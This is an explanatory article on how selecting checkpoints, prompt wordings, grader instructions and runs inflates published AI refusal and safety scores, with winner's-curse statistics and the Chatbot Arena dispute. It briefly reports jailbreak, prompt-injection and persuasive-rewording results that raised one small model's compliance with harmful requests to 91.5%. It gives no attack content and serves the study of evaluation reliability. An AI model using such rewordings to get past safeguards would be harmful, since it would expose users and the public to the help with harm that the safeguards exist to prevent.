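# How selecting checkpoints, prompts and runs affects the reliability of a published AI safety score

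## What lies behind a single safety score

Developers test large language models for potentially harmful behaviour before release and publish the results as percentages. A typical figure is the share of harmful requests that a model refused. Companies print dozens of these figures in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models, but most readers remember only the *headline safety score*. This is the single figure a developer or evaluator puts forward for a model on a safety test.

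A published safety score is usually one of several results, because developers test multiple versions of a model with more than one set of prompts, and often more than once. Someone then chooses which result to publish. That choice can change what the score is evidence for, even when the score is correct.

### How a test turns answers into a percentage

A refusal test needs a model, a list of requests and a grader. The evaluator sends each request to a *checkpoint*, a version of the model that the developer saved during training. The grader, usually another language model following written instructions but sometimes a person, marks each of the model's answers as harmful or harmless. The score is the fraction of answers marked harmless.

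Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts where the response did not help with the requested harm. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Opus 5 scored 96.34%, with a reported margin of ±0.16 points. A model can pass such a test without refusing anything, as long as its answers don't help with the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a similar measure, the safe completion rate, which counts the responses and actions that OpenAI's policies do not disallow.

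### Where the choices come in

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and a developer can test any of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, lists several checkpoints with full safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final release candidate. Anthropic took its refusal scores from the final checkpoint. For many of its dangerous-capability tests, which measure such things as biology skills that could help someone make weapons, it reported whichever checkpoint scored highest. A *reporting rule* is the procedure, stated or not, by which a developer decides which scores to publish, and Anthropic states two in this document. For Opus 5, Anthropic took its results on cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) from an earlier checkpoint and said it was confident that they hold for the final one.

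Prompts leave just as much room for selection. A *prompt variant* is one of several possible wordings or formats of the test questions or system instructions that would serve the same purpose. System instructions, or the system prompt, are the standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's message. Opus 5 scored 96.34% without a system prompt and 98.54% with a near-final version of the one used on the consumer site claude.ai. Anthropic publishes both figures, and both are correct, the first for programmers who build on the bare model and the second for people who chat with it on the website. Anyone who quotes a single number has to choose between them, and the gap is more than ten times the printed margin on either.

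The list of requests can also vary. Academic researchers often test on part of an existing prompt set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) complain that many of these researchers document their selection poorly or not at all.

A safety score also depends on the settings under which the model generates text. A language model writes by drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely fragment, which is called greedy decoding. Beyer and colleagues describe this as the dominant set-up in jailbreak research. They object to it because deployed chatbots do not run that way, and a model that looks robust under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text a good part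 of the time. Lowering the temperature makes a test more repeatable, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing so for that purpose because it changes the behaviour under study and can even widen the differences between questions. Many models also offer a mode in which they reason at length before answering. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.53% of prompts without that mode and 99.74% with it. Anthropic leads with a pooled figure of 99.64%, which avoids choosing between the two modes.

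The grader is perhaps the easiest thing to change, because a developer can mark the same answers again without rerunning the model. The choice of grader can also affect the score considerably. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular automated graders on more than five million responses and found that the graders' verdicts differed by up to 25% on particular attacks.

A *run* is one execution of a test, with its own random sampling. Unless the evaluator turns off the randomness, two runs of the same checkpoint on the same prompts will give slightly different scores. The evaluator may average them, report the first, or report the best. For attackers who adapt over a conversation, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of n attempts, and labels the resulting figure a worst case. Teams also repeat runs to correct errors. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised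 Astra's values on a set of health evaluations because the earlier ones had come from a misconfigured test. Correcting an error is right, but a team that looked for misconfigurations only after disappointing scores would be selecting results unintentionally.

The last choice is which test to feature. On child safety, Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 100% of single harmful requests. In longer conversations, where a simulated user steers towards a harmful outcome over several turns, it behaved appropriately 86% of the time without a system prompt and 99% of the time on claude.ai. Anthropic publishes all three figures, but a reader who saw only one would get a different impression of the model depending on which it was. Developers also drop some tests from their reports. OpenAI retired two older tests of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent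 models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

A *configuration* is one checkpoint, one prompt variant and one set of run settings, and each configuration yields one score. The *candidate set* is all the configurations that someone scored before choosing one for publication, and k is its size. Five checkpoints, three prompt variants and two reasoning modes make thirty possible configurations. Probably no developer scores every combination, but an outsider can rarely tell how many it did score. In describing the release process for Opus 4.6, Anthropic mentions "multiple" checkpoints but gives no number.

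### Three reasons for choosing

A developer with several checkpoints has to choose one to release, and it is sensible to consult safety scores when choosing. If the team releases the checkpoint with the highest refusal score, the published score describes the model that the public uses, but it tends to overstate how reliably that model refuses because the team selected the checkpoint for its high score. Choosing the checkpoint for its coding ability and running the refusal test afterwards would avoid this bias.

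Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless prompts, traced the fault to prompts containing images, and reduced it in later training. A developer should fix such faults. But when a developer uses a test in this way, the results shape the model's training, and the developer has already seen and acted on earlier results by the time the final score is measured.

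An evaluator must choose the prompts, the grader and the temperature, and a careful one will try several options. This does little harm if the evaluator chooses on grounds such as resemblance to real use, or on pilot work with other models, and doesn't change the procedure after seeing the new model's score. Choosing a procedure because it gives the new model a better score can make the published score less reliable.

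OpenAI built its main set of test conversations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, because its older tests had saturated. For its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, it had attacker models write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and it notes that lower refusal rates for those models are therefore to be expected. Astra's own score on these prompts may be sound, but its lead over the earlier models is harder to interpret. As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in producing Astra's training data.

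Finally, once the model is fixed and the tests are over, somebody chooses which number to publish. Miller describes a "highest number is best" mentality in language-model testing generally, where researchers customarily put the top result in bold without necessarily checking whether its lead exceeds the noise. Similarly, according to Beyer and colleagues, most papers on attacks report one operating point for their method, typically the one that maximises its success.

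How a choice affects a score depends on what the chooser looked at, not on their motive, so it is a little misleading that choosing which score to publish has the worst reputation. An engineer who ships the best-scoring of five checkpoints and a publicist who prints the best of the same five scores end up with the same number, with the same upward bias. But the engineer's number is for a model that people can use, while the publicist's may be for one that the company never released.

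### One test of four hundred requests

A hypothetical example, with invented rates, shows how much can be learned from a score that nobody has selected. An evaluator sends one checkpoint 400 harmful requests, once each, and a grader marks whether each answer is a refusal. Four hundred requests is a typical size for a public test. Beyer and colleagues put commonly used jailbreak sets at 100 to 500 prompts, though large developers have bigger ones of their own.

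The score is an estimate of the model's true refusal rate, which the evaluator cannot observe. Miller proposes treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The true refusal rate is the share of that population that the model would refuse. A new draw of 400 questions would contain a few more or a few fewer hard ones, so the score would change even if the model stayed the same.

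The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, caused by the finite number of test items and samples. For marks of one or zero it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate and n the number of requests. With p = 0.90 and n = 400 this gives √(0.09/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Roughly two tests in three will land within 1.5 points of the true rate, and about 95 in 100 within 3 points. To halve the standard error the evaluator needs four times as many requests.

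The formula assumes that the 400 requests are unrelated. If they were 100 requests in four languages, the answers to each request would tend to succeed or fail together, and the list would carry less information than its length suggests. Miller studied a mathematics test that repeats each problem in many languages and found a standard error nearly twice what a formula for unrelated questions gives. That test measured capability, and the same factor may not apply to refusals, but safety tests that run in several languages can have the same problem. The standard error also covers only random variation in the requests and answers. It does not cover anything the evaluator held fixed, such as the grader or system prompt, and changing either could move the score by much more.

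Suppose two people disagree about this model's true refusal rate. One thinks it is 93%, the other 90%. The difference matters to anyone worried about misuse, because 7 in 100 harmful requests get through at the first rate and 10 in 100 at the second. The evaluator runs the test, and the model refuses 372 of the 400 requests, or 93%.

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis is true. It is often confused with the probability that the hypothesis is true. Scores are spread around the true rate approximately in a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose height at z standard errors from the centre is proportional to e^(−z²/2). The standard error here is taken to be 1.5 points under both hypotheses. If the true rate is 93%, the observed score of 93% is at the centre of the curve, where z = 0. If the true rate is 90%, the observed score is 3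 points from the centre, so z = 2 and the curve is e^(−2), or about 0.135, times its height at the centre. The probability of exactly 372 refusals is about 6.65% if the true rate is 93% and 0.90% if it is 90%.

Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the published report is under one hypothesis than under the other. The ratio here is e², or about 7.4 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. This calculation assumes equal standard errors for simplicity. At a true rate of 93% the standard error is nearer 1.3 points, and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 9 to 1, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

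The likelihood ratio multiplies a reader's starting odds. Someone who thought the two rates equally probable should now hold odds of 7.4 to 1 for the higher one, a probability of about 88%. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against it should end at about 1.8 to 1 in favour, or 65%. A score of 91.5%, halfway between the hypotheses, would not have changed either reader's odds, and a score of 90% would have favoured the lower rate by 7.4 to 1. One honest test of this size is therefore decent evidence, though it might not convince a reader who began with strong doubts.

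The 7.4 depends on how the evaluator chose which result to publish, and the score doesn't include that information. The evaluator planned one test and would have published any result, whether 89% or 93%. Suppose the evaluator had instead scored several checkpoints, or one checkpoint under several prompt variants, and published only the highest result. The table would look the same, including the 372 refusals and the standard error of 1.5 points. What would 93% show if it were the best of several results?

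## How much safety scores vary between checkpoints, prompts and runs

If all the results the evaluator chose from were close to 93%, it would hardly matter which one was published. Selection changes what a score shows only when scores differ between the checkpoints, prompts or runs being chosen from, and its effect depends on why they differ.

One checkpoint may score higher than another because it refuses harmful requests more often, a real difference that would remain however many times the test was repeated. It may also score higher by chance, because the model sampled an unusual word in one run or the test happened to include several requests that the other checkpoint handles poorly. This random error averages out as the evaluator repeats the test with fresh samples and fresh requests. Publishing the highest of several scores inflates the figure if the scores differ only by chance. If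 the configurations really differ, the highest score picks out a better one, but it describes only that configuration.

Any observed spread mixes the two. If luck and real differences are unrelated, their squares add up:

(observed spread)² = (real spread)² + (standard error)²

Each spread here is a standard deviation. Suppose an evaluator scores five prompt variants on the 400-request test, where the standard error is 1.5 points. If the spread of the five scores is about 1.5 points, chance could account for all of it. If it is 4 points, the real spread between prompts is about √(16 − 2.25), or 3.7 points, and chance contributes little. Five scores give only rough estimates of these spreads.

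Rerunning a safety test with the same requests averages out random variation in how the model words its answers, but not the variation that comes from which requests were chosen. Most researchers who repeat safety tests reuse the same requests, so they measure only part of the random error. But a hard list lowers the scores of all the candidates that answer it, so the choice of requests adds less to the differences between them than the standard error suggests.

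### Running the same test again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so changing it can change the answer.) An automated grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature zero, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

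Many of these flips are between refusal and partial compliance, which can be hard to tell apart. Across all 20 answers, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

Larsen also measured how often a single answer matched the majority label across the five seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate how reliable a single answer is, because that answer is itself one of the five.

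A headline score averages over hundreds of prompts, so it varies much less between runs than the result on any single prompt. Take the 400-request test again, with each answer marked as refused or not. If one answer in ten randomly differs from its prompt's usual result, the standard deviation of the score over repeat runs is at most √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 points. It is about 1.1 points if all the differences come from a fifth of the prompts, which the model refuses half the time. A model can therefore answer many of the prompts inconsistently while its headline score usually stays within two or three points of its average.

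The grader causes some of the flips by labeling identical answers differently. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but graphics chips can round numbers differently between runs, and Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 154 prompts (17.6%). The grader still gave mixed labels on 9 of those prompts, and on 1 of the 643 where Llama's five answers were identical. Larsen had left the grader at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the mixed labels.

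The instability at temperature zero can disappear with other models and a stricter test for unsafe answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The verdict on whether an answer was unsafe never changed between repeats for either model, although 98% of DeepSeek's repeat answers differed in wording. Their grader ran at temperature zero and counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave usable harmful help. Larsen's three labels are more open to interpretation, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

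However, temperature zero does not guarantee a repeatable score. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with three versions they had trained further to make it safer. They tested all four checkpoints twice with greedy decoding and the same recorded settings, and the two tests ranked them differently. The version trained with GRPO had an unsafe rate 3.0 points above the original model's in one test and 5.5 points below it in the other. A team that ran only one test could have reported that GRPO made the model either less safe or safer, depending on which test it ran.

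Latif and colleagues then sampled eight answers to each of 200 prompts and found a difference of −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +1.6, so both earlier gaps were probably due to chance. Greedy decoding was much less stable here than for Zhou and colleagues, and the reason is uncertain. One plausible explanation is length, since reasoning models write a lot before they answer and a tiny rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the text. Zhou and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens (word fragments), while Latif and colleagues allowed 8,192 in their main test.

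Raising the temperature reliably makes individual answers less predictable, but its effect on the average score is inconsistent. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, and suspects that the models were becoming less coherent rather than safer. Latif and colleagues found that the unsafe rate for one version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, stayed broadly stable up to temperature 1.0.

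### Checkpoints from the same recipe, and from the same training run

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, affects its safety. They used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and two public collections of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, with the safety-related questions removed. They trained each model for five epochs, or passes through the data, saved a checkpoint after each, and repeated the process with five random seeds. Including further runs on answers that Llama had written itself, they produced 150 checkpoints.

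The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe instructions from the SORRY-Bench test that a model carries out. It varied most between seeds for Llama trained for four epochs on Dolly, where it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 with the same data and settings.

Some of those nine points are luck, because Fraser and colleagues measured the scores at temperature 0.7, where randomness in both training and answering affects the result. A score near 0.78 on 440 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points. Five scores with that much independent error would typically span 4.6 points. Luck alone should produce a smaller span here because all five checkpoints answered the same instructions, so most of the gap is probably real. But Fraser and colleagues singled it out as their most extreme case, so it is also a selected figure, and the usual gap between seeds is smaller.

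When single checkpoints were each tested five times, the scores of the fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the original models. A developer who measures how much a model's score varies between runs therefore cannot assume that the variation will stay the same after more training.

Developers more often choose among checkpoints from successive stages of one training run than among reruns with new seeds. OLMo 3's developers released checkpoints from several stages, and Latif and colleagues tested twelve of them, with one answer per prompt. On the AILuminate benchmark, the unsafe rate fell from 35.4% for the base model to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. After two more stages of training, the rate for the final version of the ordinary chat model was 9.8%. With 1,200 prompts, the standard error of each of the last two figures is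 below one point, so the five-point rise is almost certainly real.

On SORRY-Bench, the same two checkpoints scored 3.0% and 3.9%, a difference of about four instructions out of 440, which could easily be due to chance. The AILuminate results alone would give a developer good reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint on safety grounds, but the SORRY-Bench results alone would give almost none.

### Rewording the requests

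Zhou and colleagues also measured how rewording a request affects the safety of the answers. They wrote each of their 370 requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered every form of each request at temperature zero. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

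| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | English and Chinese | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

Each row gives a small set of scores to choose from. Depending on the wording, someone could report that DeepSeek-V3 gives unsafe answers to 6.8% or 20.0% of harmful requests, while the range for GPT-4o is only 4.3% to 7.0%. No single wording produced the most unsafe answers for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the original, request by request. After they corrected for making 20 comparisons, only six differences were statistically significant, and five of those were reductions in unsafe answers. They note that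 their test had limited power to detect small effects, so some of the other fourteen differences may also be real.

DeepSeek's 6.8% also needs a caveat, because the grader judged that only 82.4% of the indirect questions kept the harmful intent of the original, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings. Some had become abstract questions that a model can answer harmlessly, so an evaluator who chose this variant would be choosing a partly easier test.

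The averages don't show how often rewording changed a model's response to an individual request. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other wording. The team attributes these changes to the wording because no verdict changed when they repeated the original wording, though they ran that check on only two of the five models. Rewording also made the models newly refuse between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts.

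*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, also reports that both models refused more than 94% of slightly altered prompts, yet about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that a model did not refuse. The share of prompts with at least one such failure grows with the number of versions tested. If each version had an independent 6% chance of not being refused, that share would reach about a third with six or seven versions per prompt.

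Wordings designed to persuade or confuse can have much larger effects. Latif and colleagues tried 20 styles of rewording on 17 model configurations. Qwen2.5-1.5B carried out 13.1% of the requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the style that worked best against it. The higher figure comes from searching for the most effective style, and few evaluators would present such a style as interchangeable with a plain request. The table better shows how much an evaluator can change a score by choosing among ordinary wordings.

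Whether a wording effect is real or random depends on what the score is meant to estimate. The effect is a real difference between two specific prompts, because rerunning them does not remove it. But a reader who wants to know how a model responds to a kind of request, however people phrase it, can treat the chosen wording as a random draw from many possible wordings. An evaluator can reduce this randomness by averaging over several wordings.

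### Rewording the grader's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the models' answers fixed and varied only the grader's instructions. Six models each gave one answer to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety test. Zhang then wrote twelve versions of the grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade every answer under each version.

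Across the twelve versions of the grader's prompt, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also one of the six models under test, ranged from 4.8% to 21.9%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Some versions asked the grader to break an answer into separate claims, and some told it to act as a senior expert, but these deliberate changes affected the rates less than incidental phrasing did. DeepSeek's rate varied by up to 20.1 points among versions with the same structure and role.

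Random error cannot explain a 24-point range on a fixed set of answers. The same wordings also produced strict grades for most models, which suggests that the phrasing shifted the grader's standard. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so nobody knows which of the twelve versions was most accurate.

Copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench, account for much of this effect. Their rate of harmful responses changed by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category's rate changed by more than 5.4. In repeat runs, Larsen classed 89.3% of copyright prompts as unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts. Graders and models both seem inconsistent about whether paraphrasing a protected text counts as harm. A test confined to chemical weapons or cybercrime would probably give steadier scores than HarmBench as a whole.

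Large differences between models persisted when the grader's instructions changed. DeepSeek V3 scored as the least safe of the six models under all twelve versions. But when Zhang resampled the requests, GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 swapped order between versions in 83.6% of the resamples, so a published claim that one is safer than the other would depend on which version the grader was given.

Rules for scoring incomplete answers can have a similar effect. VibeThinker-3B often ran on without finishing, and Latif and colleagues got final answers to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts. Of these, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting each missing answer as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, although failing to finish is not the same as refusing.

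### Answer formats, scaffolds and settings

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work, for instance by splitting a task into parts. Gringras registered the plan in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

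Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand as negligible. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). It divides a question among several copies of the model, and it usually dropped the multiple-choice options in the process, so most copies received an open question. In a smaller experiment on five models, replacing multiple choice with open answers was enough to raise the sycophancy benchmark's safety score by 19.6 points and the social-bias benchmark's by 4.8. Gringras graded the two formats by different methods, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grading and do not show that the models behaved more safely.

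An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. A developer therefore cannot assume that a scaffold's average effect in another study applies to its own model.

The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%. Someone who wants a flattering score would therefore usually gain more by choosing which benchmark to feature than by choosing which scaffold to run it with.

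Some differences come from mistakes. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the same study, Gringras describes a fault in the code for extracting multiple-choice answers that produced a false 48-point gap on one benchmark, even though the scores looked normal. That account also gives the format gap on social bias as 16.2 points, while the later paper gives 4.8. Rerunning faulty code reproduces the same wrong score, so a gap that appears in every run is not necessarily a difference between models. The account also describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran one mathematics test on one model and got three different results. They traced the discrepancy to how they parsed the output and how long they let the answers run. That was a capability test, but safety tests depend on the same kind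 of software.

Small technical choices also affect tests in which an attacker tries to break a model's safeguards. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request, against Llama-3.1-8B. They varied the template that formats the conversation, the model's numerical precision and the filter on the attack's characters, using only set-ups that a competent researcher might choose. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time. It succeeded 47% of the time without a system message.

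Turning on a model's reasoning mode changes its behaviour without changing the checkpoint. When Latif and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of four sizes, the unsafe rate rose in all four. It rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest (8 billion). The increase in the largest model could be due to chance, but the other three increases are unlikely to be. In Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, reasoning had a slight effect in the opposite direction, so the results for small open models may not generalise.

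### Whether larger models vary as much

The most thorough work on seeds and repeat runs used small models. Larsen's largest model had 12 billion parameters, and he leaves open whether scores vary less for larger models. Fraser and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning made the model safer on average, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards, but the scores still varied widely between seeds.

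Zhang and Gringras both included models from 2026 and found that changing the grader or the set-up could still move scores by more than ten points. Neither measured how much a score varies between checkpoints from one training run. Outsiders can rarely measure this for a leading commercial model because its developer does not normally release intermediate checkpoints.

The best commercial models may show less spread because they fail less often. Latif and colleagues found unsafe rates between 2.5% and 5.5% for three of them on the two benchmarks. With 400 requests, the standard error is about 0.9 points at a true refusal rate of 97%, compared with 1.5 points at 90%. But a small gap near the top of the scale can mean a large relative difference in failures. Opus 4.6's scores with and without reasoning are a fifth of a point apart, with failure rates of 0.26% and 0.47%, so the model gave nearly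 twice as many harmful answers in one mode as in the other.

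## How choosing the best result inflates the score

Suppose a developer has twenty checkpoints that all refuse exactly 90% of harmful requests, and runs the 400-request test on each. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the scores will scatter around 90%, and the highest will probably be close to 93%. If the developer publishes that score, it will be almost three points too high, even though every test was sound. The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true rate of the configuration that produced it, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

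### Choosing among equally good configurations

The size of the effect follows from splitting each score into three parts:

score = true rate + shared error + own error

The shared error moves all the scores together, for instance when the list happens to contain many hard requests. Each score also has its own error, which differs between configurations. The *score correlation* is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared error. It is high when similar models answer the same requests.

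The shared error adds the same amount to every score, so it has no influence on which score is highest, and it is as likely to be positive as negative. Picking the highest score among equally good configurations therefore means picking the largest own error. For k configurations with normally distributed errors, the best score averages

true rate + standard error × √(1 − correlation) × m(k)

where m(k) is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, the probability that all k draws do is Φ(x)^k, and m(k) is the mean of that distribution. The table applies the formula to the 400-request test at a true rate of 90%.

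| Configurations tried (k) | m(k) | Average best score, independent errors | Average best score, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 92.3% | 91.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 92.8% | 91.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 93.8% | 92.1% |

Each further try adds less than the one before. With independent errors, five configurations add 1.7 points, and another 95 add only 2.0 more. (Refusal scores near 90% are slightly lopsided, so the exact figure for the best of 20 is about a tenth of a point lower.)

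The usual error bar does not account for choosing the best score. The 95% interval lies entirely above the true rate about 2.5% of the time for a single planned test, but about 40% of the time for the best of 20 independent scores (1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40). A published score of 93% is therefore unsurprising for a model whose true rate is 90% if that score is the best of 20.

A developer can estimate the correlation from how often two checkpoints disagree on individual requests. Two checkpoints that each refuse 90% of the 400 requests would disagree on about 72 of them if their errors were independent, and on about 22 if the correlation were 0.7. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use the same idea when they take half the variance of the difference between two candidates' marks as the noise that can affect the choice between them. A high correlation reduces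 the inflation from choosing, but the published score still contains the shared error, which may be large.

### When some configurations really are better

Real checkpoints differ, so part of the top-scoring checkpoint's lead may be genuine. If the true rates vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors are still independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.80 points. The best of 20 then exceeds the average by 1.80 × 1.87, or 3.37 points, and the developer would publish about 93.4%.

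To find how much of that lead is real, divide the variance of the true rates by the variance of the scores:

1² / (1² + 1.5²) = 0.31

This is the *shrinkage factor*. It is below one half because luck varies more here than the true rates do. If both are normally distributed, a configuration's expected true lead over the average is 0.31 times its measured lead. For the best of 20, the expected true lead is 1.04 points, which gives an expected true rate of 91.0%. The other 2.33 points of its measured lead are luck.

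Hu and Tang trace this calculation to the breeder's equation in genetics. If a farmer breeds only from the highest-yielding cows, the daughters beat the herd's average by less than their mothers did, because part of the mothers' lead came from good pasture or a good year.

Trying more configurations raises the real gain and the inflation in the same proportion, so the shrinkage factor does not depend on k. Using 1,600 requests instead of 400 raises the factor to 0.64, and the best of 20 then leads by 2.3 points, of which 1.5 are real. Giving every checkpoint the same requests also raises it. At a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 0.60 and the lead is 2.4 points, of which 1.4 are real.

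The published score in this example overstates the chosen checkpoint's true rate by 2.33 points. The developer also misses out on a better checkpoint, since picking the highest score gets a true rate of 91.0% on average, while the best of the 20 would have about 91.9%. Multiplying every lead by 0.31 corrects the overstatement, but the ranking stays the same, so the developer still chooses the same checkpoint. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three definitions of the winner's curse for randomised experiments and concludes that the right correction depends on the decision-maker's objective and on how large the real effects are likely to be. Some of the corrections it compares use the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the bias.

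A developer can apply shrinkage, but a reader who sees only 93.4% cannot, because it requires the average and spread of all the scores. It also assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve. If nineteen checkpoints are near-copies and the twentieth had a new kind of safety training, its high score may be mostly real, and the standard factor would shrink it too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) offers a more flexible model, in which one parameter sets the overall amount of shrinkage and another adjusts it for each experiment. This model allows for an occasional large effect, but someone still has to choose the settings for how common such effects are.

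### Whether users get the chosen configuration

If the developer releases the checkpoint that scored 93.4%, users get a model that refuses about 91% of harmful requests. The score overstates the model's refusal rate by 2.3 points, but choosing this checkpoint still makes the released model one point safer than the average candidate.

Now suppose the 20 configurations are prompt variants for one checkpoint, with the same spread of true rates. The developer again publishes the best result, about 93.4%. Real users will use other wordings too, and if the 20 variants are typical of what they write, the model will refuse about 90% of their harmful requests. The published score then overstates the refusal rate users get by the full 3.4 points. A larger test would remove only part of this overstatement, because even with unlimited requests and no random error, the best of the 20 wordings would score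 1.9 points above the average.

Whether the real part of the gain reaches users therefore depends on what the developer chose between. A system prompt built into the developer's chatbot benefits people who use the chatbot, but not programmers who call the model without that prompt. Repeat runs of the same configuration differ only by chance, so the best run scores highest only by luck. Changing the grader's instructions, as Zhang did, does not change the model's behaviour.

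### Twenty-seven private variants on a chatbot leaderboard

The most detailed public dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by popularity rather than safety. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from their match results. A chatbot that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their matchups.

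Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the team also collected 5,864 contests directly from the site and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had 16 more from Meta. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers. Companies saw the scores of their private models and could withdraw any they did not wish to release. LMArena did not publish those scores and the team did not see them, so the audit cannot show how much Meta's multiple tries raised its published score.

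To estimate the possible gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. The best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, which does not match the main text or the appendix. In another simulation, a company with a weaker family of models overtook a stronger rival because it tested several variants privately while the rival submitted only one.

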